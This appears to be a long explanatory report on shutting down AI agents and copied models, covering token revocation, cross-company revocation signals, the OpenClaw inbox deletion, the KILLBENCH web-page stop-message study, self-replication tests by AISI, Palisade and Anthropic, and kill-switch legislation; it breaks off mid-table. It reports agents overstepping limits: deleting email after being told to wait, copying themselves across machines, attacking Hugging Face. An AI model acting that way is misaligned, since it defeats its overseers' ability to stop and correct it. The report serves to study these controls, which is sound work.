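A company that knows an agent is its own can still struggle to cut off the agent's access to other companies' services. The purchasing agent has accounts at a marketplace, a bank, a mail provider and a freight site, and each decides separately whether to accept a request. Many companies manage such access through an identity provider, whose software checks who or what is asking for access and issues the tokens that grant it. Okta is one such provider, and its product for AI agents has a feature it calls a kill switch.

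### What Okta's kill switch does

In a support article, Okta explains that an administrator has to disable three things by hand: the agent's record, the application linked to that record, and the authorization server, which issues the agent's tokens. Once all three are off, the agent can't get new tokens, but the ones it already has keep working until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

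When Okta wrote its article, nothing the agent did could trigger the switch, though Okta was planning automatic triggers. Customers who want a fast response have to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the staff who respond. Having a person decide prevents some false stops, but it takes time. TechTarget recommends, in a guide for businesses, that a kill switch take effect within fractions of a second. Someone who gets an alert on a Sunday night and has to find three settings will probably need several minutes.

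In a product announcement, Okta claims that its Universal Logout for AI Agents can "instantly revoke all access tokens" and remove the agent's access throughout a company's systems. This may be the extra revocation step that the support article leaves to the administrator. But Okta's technical help page, *Universal Logout revocations*, lists only the tokens that Okta issues and notes that each application manages its own tokens. If the bank issued the purchasing agent's payment token, Okta can't cancel it without the bank's help.

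### Why an issued token outlives the order

Many of these tokens follow OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program use an account without knowing its password. The program often receives two tokens. It sends the access token, which may last an hour, with every request. The refresh token lasts longer, and the program uses it only to get a new access token when the old one expires.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how a program can ask an authorization server to cancel a token. A server that follows this standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens. The standard only recommends that it be able to cancel access tokens, because some services check them without contacting the server that issued them.

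An access token can be either a reference number or self-contained. A reference number means nothing by itself, so the marketplace has to check it with the authorization server at every request, and learns of a cancellation at the next one. A self-contained token has the agent's permissions and an expiry time written into it, so the marketplace can check it without contacting the server. This is faster and keeps working if the server is down, but the marketplace may go on accepting a token that the server cancelled half an hour ago.

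Suppose the purchasing agent has a self-contained token that is valid for 60 minutes, renewed just before the administrator finished disabling the three components. If the agent acts ten times a minute, it can take up to 600 actions after the shutdown order. If the order arrives at a random point in the token's life, the token has 30 minutes left on average, enough for 300 actions. If one in twenty actions is a purchase, the company could make up to 30 more steel purchases, based on the 600-action maximum.

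The agent can also act before the order takes effect. If staff need 15 minutes to notice the alert and 5 to disable everything, an agent that acts 10 times a minute can perform another 200 actions. In general, an agent that acts *r* times a minute can perform at most *r*(*D* + *L*) actions after the alert, where *D* is the delay and *L* is the token lifetime, both in minutes. Here that is 10 × (20 + 60) = 800.

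Shorter lifetimes reduce this number, and Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest them as an alternative to immediate revocation.

| Token lifetime | Most actions after new tokens stop | Average | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 600 | 300 | 24 |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 50 | 144 |
| 5 minutes | 50 | 25 | 288 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 5 | 1,440 |

The drawback of short-lived tokens is that the agent depends more on the authorization server. If the server fails for five minutes, an agent with one-minute tokens will lose access. An agent with 60-minute tokens will lose access only if its renewal falls within those five minutes, a chance of about 8%. Even so, Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told IT Brew that he recommends time-limited credentials so that agents don't run forever.

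A reply from the authorization server isn't good evidence that the agent has lost access. Under the standard, the server sends the same success code whether it has cancelled a valid token or received one that was already invalid, so an administrator who submits the wrong token gets no warning. Even after a real cancellation, notice of it may reach some servers later than others. An inspector should try the old token at the marketplace immediately, because 61 minutes later it would have expired and the marketplace would refuse it even if nobody had revoked it.

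The standard also requires a cancellation request to come from the program that received the token, with that program's own credentials. A supplier who sees absurd orders therefore can't send one, and if the harness has crashed, the company may have to send the request on its behalf. The account's owner and the server that issued the token can cancel the token by other means.

### Sending the revocation to other companies

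API Evangelist, a site about software interfaces, gives the example of an employee who is fired forty minutes after receiving a one-hour token. The token stays valid for another twenty minutes, and OAuth has no message that would tell the company accepting it about the firing. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, approved three specifications for such messages, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*. The Shared Signals Framework covers how companies deliver the messages. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages about login sessions, and a third specification defines messages about account security, such as a notice that an account has been disabled.

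The most relevant message in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) is "session revoked". It includes the sender, the recipient and the session, and can also include the time and a reason. The sender can also describe a group of sessions, such as all of one user's sessions on one device, which would help with an agent that has opened many. The specification covers "human or robotic users", so it can apply to agents. Services can also report when a session starts, which would help the company keep a list of where its agent is logged in.

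If the marketplace received this message and acted on it within five seconds, the purchasing agent could complete about one more action instead of 600. Slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM show that the messages carry a digital signature. The bank could therefore check who sent a stop signal, which partly addresses its worry about false ones.

The specification's main limit is that it is written for "cooperating" companies. The recipient must have agreed to receive the messages, and it decides what to do with them. *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) names Google, Apple, IBM, Jamf, Okta and SailPoint among the adopters. Tulshibagwale co-wrote the specification and works for SGNL, which sells products based on it. None of the companies he names is a bank or a steel marketplace. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products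 that claim to work together, but a product doesn't have to support every kind of message. The purchasing company would need to ask each of its four services whether it accepts "session revoked" messages and how quickly it acts on them.

### What continues without a token

Even if every service successfully revoked an agent's access, that would not recall emails the agent had sent or cancel payments a bank had accepted. The bank checks the agent's access token when it accepts a payment and has no particular reason to check it again before sending the money.

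Scheduled jobs are harder to keep track of, because some products are designed to catch up on work after an interruption. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of scheduled tasks in Cowork, its agent for general office work. If the computer is asleep when a task is due, Cowork skips the task and runs it automatically after the computer wakes. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), some interrupted tasks also resume after a restart in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Most users will welcome this, but somebody who stops a faulty agent by shutting the laptop on Friday may find it working again on Monday. They should delete the schedule and the unfinished tasks before turning the machine back on.

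Whether disabling an agent also cuts off its sub-agents depends largely on how the operator set up their access. The OAuth standard recommends that when someone revokes a refresh token, the server also cancel all access tokens from the same authorisation, if it can cancel access tokens. If the purchasing agent's two sub-agents work under its authorisation, they should lose access when it does. If the operator registered each of them separately, disabling the main agent leaves both running with valid credentials. The administrator would then have to disable three records, three applications and at least one authorisation server.

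Separate credentials would still let the company cut off the sub-agent that chases late deliveries while the other continues to collect quotes. In the same IT Brew article, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises IT staff to inventory all their agents and divide them into small groups that they can manage together. Without such an inventory, separate credentials seem worse than shared ones, because the administrator can't disable an agent that nobody remembers creating.

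### Undoing what the agent has done

Databases can handle interruptions well by treating several changes as one transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If an agent stops halfway through updating the company's stock records, the database returns to its earlier state. TechTarget notes that this rollback may lose only that transaction's data. It also describes a quarantine, in which someone suspends a queue of transactions without ending the agent and later decides whether to release them or roll them back.

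This works within systems one company controls. The purchasing company can't roll back the marketplace's database or the supplier's production line. Reversing something there takes a new action that somebody else may refuse, as with the $50,000 deposit.

| What the agent did | How someone could undo it | What could prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the company's stock records | Restore the earlier version | Staff have since relied on the new figures |
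| Submitted a payment that is still in the queue | The bank cancels it | The bank's deadline for cancelling has passed |
| Made a payment that has arrived | The supplier returns the money | The supplier refuses or is insolvent |
| Ordered steel | The supplier cancels the order | The supplier has already cut the steel |
| Moved emails to the trash | Restore them | Someone has emptied the trash |
| Sent a confidential price list to a competitor | Nobody can | The competitor has read it |

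A company can prepare for such cases by delaying the actions that it can't reverse. Suppose the bank holds each of the agent's payments for two hours before sending it, and the agent's token lasts an hour. Every payment the agent makes after the stop order is then still in the queue when the token expires, and staff have at least another hour to cancel it. Suppliers would get their money two hours later, which they would hardly notice. A delay is less practical for email, where people expect quick answers, though the company could delay messages with attachments.

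### The inbox deletion of February 2026

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, tried to stop an agent, OpenClaw, by typing to it. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot. She had asked OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compact its record of the conversation, replacing older material with a shorter version, and in doing so it lost her instruction to wait.

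At 6:00 p.m., Meta's AI alignment director asked her OpenClaw agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands that moved old emails to the trash. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her Mac mini and ended the processes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

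Yue called it a rookie mistake, but the design of the stop command also contributed. Commenters told her that OpenClaw recognises a plain "stop" as a fixed command. Ordinary software then ends the run, whatever the model would have done. None of Yue's messages seem to have matched a recognised command, and people in a hurry are unlikely to remember a list of accepted phrases.

OpenClaw (2026) extended the list in its next test release, dated the following day. It added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", in almost exactly her words, along with stop words in several other languages. The software still requires the whole message to match, so "Stop don't do anything" might well fail again. This strictness is reasonable because an instruction like "stop ordering from that supplier" shouldn't shut down the whole agent. A stop button on the phone would avoid the problem because it would have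 only one meaning.

Yue might also have been able to cancel OpenClaw's access to her mail account from her phone. But if her mail provider had kept accepting OpenClaw's existing token until it expired, running to the computer could still have been the fastest way to stop the deletions.

### What the service on the other side can do

When an agent authorised by an account's owner sends a burst of deletions, the mail provider can refuse the requests, even though it doesn't control the agent and may not know that an agent is making them. Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, tells IT Brew that companies should control their own agents and use their existing attack detection to keep other people's agents from abusing their systems. The steel marketplace, for example, could freeze an account that places ten large orders in an hour and ask a person at the company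 to confirm them.

Blocking an agent is a service's most dependable option because it doesn't require the agent's cooperation. However, it works only at that service, and it can also block people who share the agent's account. If a purchasing agent uses an accountant's login, for example, freezing the account locks out the accountant, who may be trying to cancel the agent's orders.

Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at each site where someone can halt it. Some evidence suggests that this capacity is what is missing. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly technical for agentic systems and mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms. The classification depends on what people happened to report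 about each incident. Still, it is consistent with the position of the marketplace, which is free to freeze a customer's account but may have no tool for freezing only an agent's activity on it.

### Telling the agent to stop through a web page

A service can also try to stop the agent itself by placing a message on a page that the agent reads. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, measured how well this works with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful assignments in eight categories, such as collecting personal data or looking for weaknesses in websites. The websites were copied or invented, and ran in a closed test environment. The second page each agent visited contained a stop message, and the researchers recorded whether the agent halted there, before doing anything harmful.

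The experiment used four kinds of message: a direct command, a legal notice citing laws on computer misuse, a text selected by software that tried many candidates on other models, and a string of characters optimised against one small model. The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and a version of Qwen modified to remove its tendency to refuse. Some agents refused the assignment before they reached the message, so the rates below exclude those cases.

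| Message | Average share of agents that halted |
|---|---|
| Text selected by software | 47% |
| Direct command | 46% |
| Legal notice | 23% |
| Optimised string | 4% |

Halt rates varied widely across combinations of message, model and set-up. The best combination halted 98% of agents. Averaged over all four messages, GPT-5.2 halted in 46% of cases and Gemma4 in 9%. The model with its refusals removed halted more than a third of the time for the two strongest messages, but almost never for the legal notice.

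When owners had told their agents beforehand to ignore such messages, the best text halted only 16% of agents and the direct command halted 8%. The method is most needed against people who deliberately deploy harmful agents, but they can weaken it by adding such an instruction in a minute.

The message also stops agents that are doing nothing wrong. Lee and colleagues ran 250 harmless tasks on GPT-5.2. The agent completed 79% of them without a message, 22% with the text selected by software, and less than 2% with the legal notice or the direct command. If 1,000 agents visited a marketplace, ten of them malicious, and all behaved like GPT-5.2 in these tests, the selected text would halt about five of the malicious agents and make about 560 of the legitimate ones fail. Lee and colleagues suggest placing messages only where an agent could do serious harm, such as on payment pages. This would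 reduce the damage, but the purchasing agent also needs payment pages for its legitimate work.

These figures probably overstate how often the message would stop real agents, because every agent in the test that hadn't already refused was sure to see it. A real agent might never visit the page, or might read it in a form that leaves the message out. The researchers ran each combination only once, and they measured whether agents stopped, not whether stopping them prevented any harm.

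This method also conflicts with ordinary security. Attackers hide instructions in web pages to take over other people's agents, so developers try to train their models to ignore instructions found there. A model that resists such attacks well, as Fable 5 seemed to in Biyani and colleagues' tests, should also ignore the marketplace's message unless it can tell that the message is genuine. Lee and colleagues regard their messages as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for giving agents rules they have to follow.

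### Agent identifiers

An authenticated channel would need a way to identify the agent at the other end. Sherlock recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who started it, with permissions only for its task. If the purchasing agent had its own identity, the marketplace could freeze the agent without blocking the accountant's login. The "session revoked" message would also be more useful, because it has to name something both companies recognise.

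Identifiers would help most when the same agent causes trouble at several services. With a shared identifier, the marketplace and the bank could tell that the odd orders and the odd payments came from the same agent, without waiting for the company to connect them.

Showing every service the same identifier also creates the privacy problem, because the services can use it to combine their records. The combined records could reveal the purchasing company's suppliers, its prices and how quickly it pays. The exposure would be worse for a private person whose agent books a medical appointment and compares loans. That person may have used different accounts to keep their health and finances separate.

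One solution is to give the agent a different identifier at each service and let the identity provider keep the list that connects them. A clinic and a lender, for example, couldn't match their records on the agent, but the provider could still revoke the agent's access to both with one order. Services that needed to compare records would have to ask the provider, which might be slow or refuse. The provider would also hold a very sensitive list. This still seems better, because a shutdown requires one party that can reach all the accounts but doesn't require the services to know about each other.

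Evasion is a harder objection to answer. A signature can prevent someone from inventing an identifier, but it can't make an agent present one. An agent can operate an ordinary browser under a person's login, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials. A service could refuse all automated visitors that don't present an identifier, but it would first have to recognise that they are automated. A strict filter could also shut out people who use software to operate web pages for them, for example because they can't use a mouse.

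Identifiers are therefore useful mainly when an honest operator's agent makes a mistake, as with the purchasing agent and Yue's inbox. Such cases are probably far more common than deliberate attacks. Requiring an identifier on every website would do more harm than good, because it would take a lot of privacy from ordinary users and barely hinder determined attackers. The case for requiring one at a bank is much stronger, because the bank already knows who its customers are. It could block any program from making payments until the customer had registered it and named someone who can stop it.

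## Models whose weights have been copied

Stopping a model requires control of the servers it runs on, which Anthropic had when it withdrew Fable 5. Once somebody else has a copy of the weights, the developer controls only some of those servers. A bank can still block an agent's payments without knowing which model the agent uses, but this only protects the account, and the model keeps running.

### How copies leave the developer's control

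A developer may publish a model's weights for anyone to download (an open release), someone may steal them, or a model running as an agent may copy its own weights to another machine without permission.

| | Who runs the copy | What the developer can still stop | Who else can stop a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone who has downloaded it, usually lawfully | Its own service and its own download page | Each person or company that runs one, or their cloud provider |
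| Theft | The thief, or whoever receives the file | Its own service, which the thief doesn't need | Cloud providers and police, if they can find the machine |
| Self-copying | Possibly no person at all | The original, and any copies on its own machines | The owner of each machine, once they notice |

After an open release, the people best placed to stop a copy are those who run it. If the purchasing company ran an open-weight model on its rented machine, it could stop inference without the developer's help, so its own agent would be easier to stop. But a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, reported in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data-security software, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but the result fits the state of the stop commands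 in common agent frameworks.

If a cloud provider finds a copy of a model's stolen weights, the customer storing it has no right to keep it. The developer could give providers a fingerprint of the weight file and ask them to search for matching files. But the fingerprint changes if the thief alters even one weight, and providers can't search machines they don't own.

A model that has copied itself may have no operator who could receive a shutdown order. The owner of the machine it runs on never agreed to run it and would presumably want to remove it, but has to discover it first. These routes can also combine. For example, a thief might publish stolen weights, or a lawfully downloaded model might copy itself to a third party's machine.

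### What Alibaba could do about Qwen3.6-27B

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

If Alibaba discovered a dangerous fault in the model after releasing it, the company could turn the model off on its own cloud, remove the file from its download pages and ask other sites to do the same. It could also publish a corrected version and warn users. Most careful companies would probably move to the corrected version, and some people who hadn't yet downloaded the original would no longer find it.

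Alibaba could not delete the file from someone else's drive or make anyone install the correction. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, explains that developers can't patch weaknesses in open-weight models because they no longer host the weights. Anyone can also cheaply remove these models' trained refusals, as someone had done with one of the Qwen models tested in KILLBENCH.

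Alibaba also has no list of the copies. Download counts don't provide one, because a company may run one download on a thousand servers while another download is never used. Alibaba could therefore show at most that its own servers had stopped.

In one test run by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from the United States to Canada, Finland and India and left a working copy in each country, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Alibaba, which developed the model, could not have stopped those copies by doing anything to its own servers. Stopping them all without the machine owners' cooperation would have required legal authority in four countries.

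Developers have more control over closed models, but this advantage may not last long. AISI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months in 2025. If that is still roughly right, an ability that a developer can withdraw today by switching off a closed model will be available within a year in open models that nobody can recall.

### Whether models could sustain copies of themselves

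AISI uses a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best on simplified versions of the early stages, which involve obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install copies on new machines and to keep access to those machines, which matters most for whether copies would last.

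AISI notes that it ran these tests in a closed environment and simulated services such as payment processors where it could. The tests also cover separate skills, which a model in the real world would have to combine without anyone noticing. AISI therefore uses RepliBench mainly to identify models that probably can't copy themselves because they can't do the component tasks. A model that can do them all might still fail to copy itself. AISI judged that the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but these results are now more than a year old.

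Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that three open-weight Qwen models each broke into a test server and installed a complete working copy of themselves, and that the copies could then do the same to new targets. The Decoder reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year and that each successful copy took about 50 minutes on average.

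Palisade told the models to copy themselves, so its results show that they can do it but not whether they would do it unprompted. The targets were also easy because the researchers had planted the weaknesses, as the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly points out in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thinks that even moderate monitoring would make the outcome much less frightening, because sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. As far as he knows, no language model has copied itself this way outside a test.

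O'Reilly's objection is strongest for large models on well-run company networks. It is weaker for small models on devices that nobody monitors. Anthropic studied this second case in October 2026, examining whether models could spread among internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion weights could carry out the individual steps of spreading but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed it in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps.

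The researchers estimated that if small models keep improving at the same rate, one that runs on low-cost devices could copy itself by the end of 2026. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* adds that wide autonomous spread is not imminent and that the researchers expect early versions might be slow. The date is extrapolated from a trend, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, so it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat the tests.

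These results make self-copying on poorly protected machines a realistic concern, but they don't show that copies could survive for weeks while owners, cloud providers and police tried to remove them.

### The chance of stopping every copy

Suppose somebody knows where every copy is and can stop each one with probability 0.99. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all *n* copies stop is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

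P(all stop) = 0.99ⁿ

If responders stop each copy with probability 0.99, independently of the others, they have about a 90% chance of stopping all of them when there are 10 copies. With 100 copies, the chance falls to 37%, so at least one will probably survive. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 100, the responders would need to stop each one with probability 0.999.

Real failures are not independent. If a hundred copies run in one data centre, a single order to its operator may stop them all, but if the operator ignores the order, they all keep running. Throughout the table, the average chance of stopping a copy is 0.99 and the expected number of survivors is about one.

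| Situation with 100 copies | Chance that all stop | What usually happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt succeeds or fails independently | 0.37 | One or two copies survive |
| Ten data centres hold ten copies each, and each group stops or survives together | 0.90 | Ten copies survive |
| One order stops all of them or none | 0.99 | All 100 survive |
| 99 copies are easy to stop (0.999 each), but one is well hidden (0.10) | 0.09 | The hidden copy survives |

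Stopping every copy requires every shutdown attempt to succeed. If each copy's own chance of being stopped stays the same, shared causes of failure make a complete stop more likely, because the failures tend to happen together. But when a shared attempt fails, many more copies survive. In a process plant, shared causes make a shutdown less likely because they also disable the backup channels.

The last row may be closest to reality for stolen and self-copied models. A few copies in unknown places can make a complete stop unlikely even when the average looks good, and nobody can calculate the chance of a complete stop without knowing how many such copies exist. The people or agents running the copies may also react to a shutdown. If a thief responds to the first one by moving the remaining copies, each successful shutdown makes the next harder.

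The importance of stopping every copy depends on the danger. If a faulty open-weight model gives bad medical advice, stopping 99 of 100 copies prevents most of the harm. But if a model can copy itself, one remaining copy could replace the others. If every copy made another every 50 minutes, the average pace in Palisade's tests, one copy would become 128 in under six hours. Copying should be much slower on real networks, but people trying to stop such a model would still need to keep searching for copies after the first round.

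### Stopping the computers instead of the model

A copied model can lose its safeguards and its connection to the developer, but it still needs hardware and electricity. The measures below act on the hardware or on access to it.

| Measure | What it covers | Collateral damage | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a cloud account | Whatever runs under that account at one provider | The customer's other work | False reports, or political pressure to cut off a customer |
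| Cutting a data centre's power | Every machine in the building, if backup power goes off too | All its other customers | An attack on a rival or an unjustified government order |
| Chips that need a renewed licence | Only chips built with this feature | Lawful work stops if renewal fails | Whoever controls the licences can disable other people's chips |
| NVIDIA Sentry | Probably only systems whose owners use it | Harmless agents that it quarantines by mistake | Anyone who takes over its controls could block useful agents |

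Closing a cloud account is usually the narrowest of these measures. The provider can already do it technically, and its contract with the customer usually allows it. But the provider may not know which model a customer is running, and the customer may be a victim. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a Modal customer's machine, so closing that account would also have cut off the customer. A copy with access to accounts at other providers would keep running.

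Cutting a data centre's power can stop every copy running in the building, including those whose account holder is unknown. Apart from the legal delays and backup generators that Colgan and colleagues described, the main weakness of this measure is that the weights stay on the disks. An automatic restart could load them again when the power returns, so somebody has to find and remove the copy before then. Cutting power would also do little about copies on household devices, which are spread across thousands of buildings.

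The processor itself could require a licence to run. In one version, the chip stores a key for checking signatures and runs only while it has a signed, unexpired licence. The issuer can stop the chip by letting the licence lapse, just as the purchasing company's control server could let the agent's bank token lapse.

As with tokens, a shorter licence lets the issuer stop a chip sooner but makes the chip rely more on the issuer. A chip with a weekly licence could run for up to seven days after the issuer decides to stop it. If licences lasted only an hour, a two-hour outage at the issuer would halt every chip that depends on it. The issuer also has to know which chips are running the copy. Otherwise, it could only let the licences lapse for a whole data centre or region. Existing chips without the feature would keep working.

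NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argues that kill switches create single points of failure that attackers could exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found basic flaws. NVIDIA has a commercial reason for this position, since foreign customers may not want to buy chips that someone in another country can switch off. But the danger is real, because anyone who stole the licence issuer's key or gained control of its service could disable hospitals and banks along with the rogue model. Requiring several organisations to agree before a licence lapses would reduce this risk but also slow down an emergency stop.

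Knowing where the chips are could help investigators find the right building, but they couldn't tell from the location which model is running there. In *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*, Mujtaba describes software that lets data-centre customers track their NVIDIA processors. The company says the software has no kill switch.

NVIDIA launched Sentry on 28 September 2026. IT Brew describes it as hardware-level protection that aims to monitor agents and quarantine those that go outside their boundaries. *Agentic AI / Generative AI*, a page on NVIDIA's developer blog, presents it as a way to secure agents while they run. These are the vendor's claims, and an independent test would need to measure how many escapes Sentry misses and how many harmless agents it stops. Sentry could help a company keep its own agents from getting out, but someone who has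 stolen a model's weights or deliberately removed its safeguards has no reason to install it.

### RAND's options against an AI system already at large

If nobody can find the copies, the remaining options affect whole countries. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who considers a global cutoff close to impossible, examined three measures against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He considered only options that the United States could in theory use alone, on short notice and with global reach, so his paper doesn't assess local measures such as closing cloud accounts. Those might work much better while there are few copies.

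The first option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics over a wide area. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI* notes that the United States produced a powerful pulse in 1962 by detonating a hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific. Such a pulse could damage electronics in hospitals as well as the computers running the rogue model. It could also destroy the communications needed to coordinate the rest of the response, and another nuclear power might mistake the explosion for an attack.

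Vermeer's second option is to shut down the global internet, for example by interfering with the protocols that pass traffic between its separate networks. This could prevent the model from spreading further and cut its copies off from each other, but it would not stop a copy on a machine that has its own power. Disconnecting the whole internet may also be practically impossible because it has so many cables and alternative routes. A partial shutdown could leave some copies connected while interrupting payments and emergency services.

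The third option is to deploy specialised "tool AI" to find or obstruct the rogue system. This would probably do less physical damage than the other two options, but the tool AI might have to enter strangers' computers without permission to reach copies there. If the tool AI could also copy itself, people might later struggle to remove it.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports RAND's findings that none of the three options it examined is reliable, that each could cause severe damage, and that some could provoke nuclear retaliation. This is a good argument for acting early, though it doesn't show that every response to a copied model would fail. A stolen model that needs a rack of expensive processors can run in far fewer places than one that fits on a household device. Vox observes that Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. Their developers have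 lists of those data centres, but would have no such list for a model that had escaped.

A separate RAND exercise, *Infinite Potential*, suggests that a government might not get as far as choosing an option. Participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. Hugging Face had the same difficulty in July, even though its attackers came from a single company that could still switch them off.

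### What California's SB 1047 meant by "full shutdown"

A law can prevent such emergencies only if it applies before the weights leave the developer. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model. The bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million, as well as some large modifications of those models.

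A full shutdown meant ending the model's training and stopping the operation of the model and its derivatives wherever the developer controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies. A developer that had released a covered model openly could have met this duty by switching off its own servers, even if thousands of other people continued to run the same weights.

Qwen3.6-27B would probably have fallen outside the bill. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight for each token, a word or piece of a word in the training text. A model with 27 billion weights would therefore need more than 600 trillion tokens to reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, far more than developers are known to use. The threshold was based on the scale of training, but how easily people can copy and run a model depends more on its size.

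The best argument for the "controlled by" limit is that nobody can promise to shut down a computer they can't reach. Without the limit, a developer who openly released a covered model would have been in breach as soon as somebody downloaded it. That would have effectively banned open release of covered models, even those that turned out to be harmless. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the bill's campaign, says that developers could still release covered models openly after testing them and reasonably determining that they lacked highly hazardous abilities.

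The objection is that the duty shrinks as the danger grows, because a developer that publishes its weights has to be able to stop only its own copies, while one that keeps them private has to be able to stop every copy. Both cases are called a "full shutdown", and people who heard that a developer had carried one out would reasonably assume that the model was no longer running anywhere.

The bill's other provisions partly answer this objection. It barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers also had to protect the weights against theft and report any theft or escape to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it. The main decision would therefore have come before release, while the developer could still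 keep the weights private. This seems the right time for it, provided that tests can reveal the danger, though they can't account for everything people may later add to the model.

Separately, operators of large computing clusters had to be able to shut down whatever a customer was using to train or run models if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have reached some copies beyond the developer's control. But even the smallest cluster the bill covered was powerful enough, in theory, to train a model at the threshold in about twelve days. Running a copied model takes far less computing power, so a thief could have used a smaller provider without this duty.

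Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that his September 2026 order asks experts to consider an emergency shutoff again. Those experts, and Congress with H.R. 9917, will also have to decide whether a shutdown duty should cover copies the developer doesn't control. Developers can meet a duty limited to the copies they control, and inspectors can test whether they have met it. If lawmakers keep that limit, they should require any shutdown announcement to disclose whether the weights have been published or stolen, because the public can't otherwise tell how much the shutdown has stopped.

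## The AI Kill Switch Act and other shutdown laws

Two members of the US House of Representatives, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would let a federal official order a company to shut down an AI system and would require the government to check that the company had complied. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. As of 4 October, the bill was with a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Moran was its only cosponsor.

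### Who the bill would cover

The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold the new power and exercise it through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The power would apply to any "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. If those prices halved, a system would need twice as much computing power to qualify.

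A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

- It operates a covered technology or a system that incorporates one.
- It makes the technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
- With its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts anyone who operates or provides the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It also wouldn't cover the purchasing company, which doesn't provide the model to anyone else. It might cover a cloud company that resells a model, which would be useful because Anthropic needed Amazon's help to cut off access to Fable 5 on Bedrock.

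The revenue condition could exclude new models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "the technology" means one particular model, Anthropic would not have been a covered entity for Fable 5 when the government acted three days after its release. If it means all of a company's large models together, Anthropic presumably would have been. The second reading makes more sense, because people know least about a model when it is new. The Secretary could settle this in the new rules on both definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

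### The four required capabilities

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain four technical capabilities. The table shows how they would apply to the purchasing agent, assuming it runs on a covered model.

| Capability | What it would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
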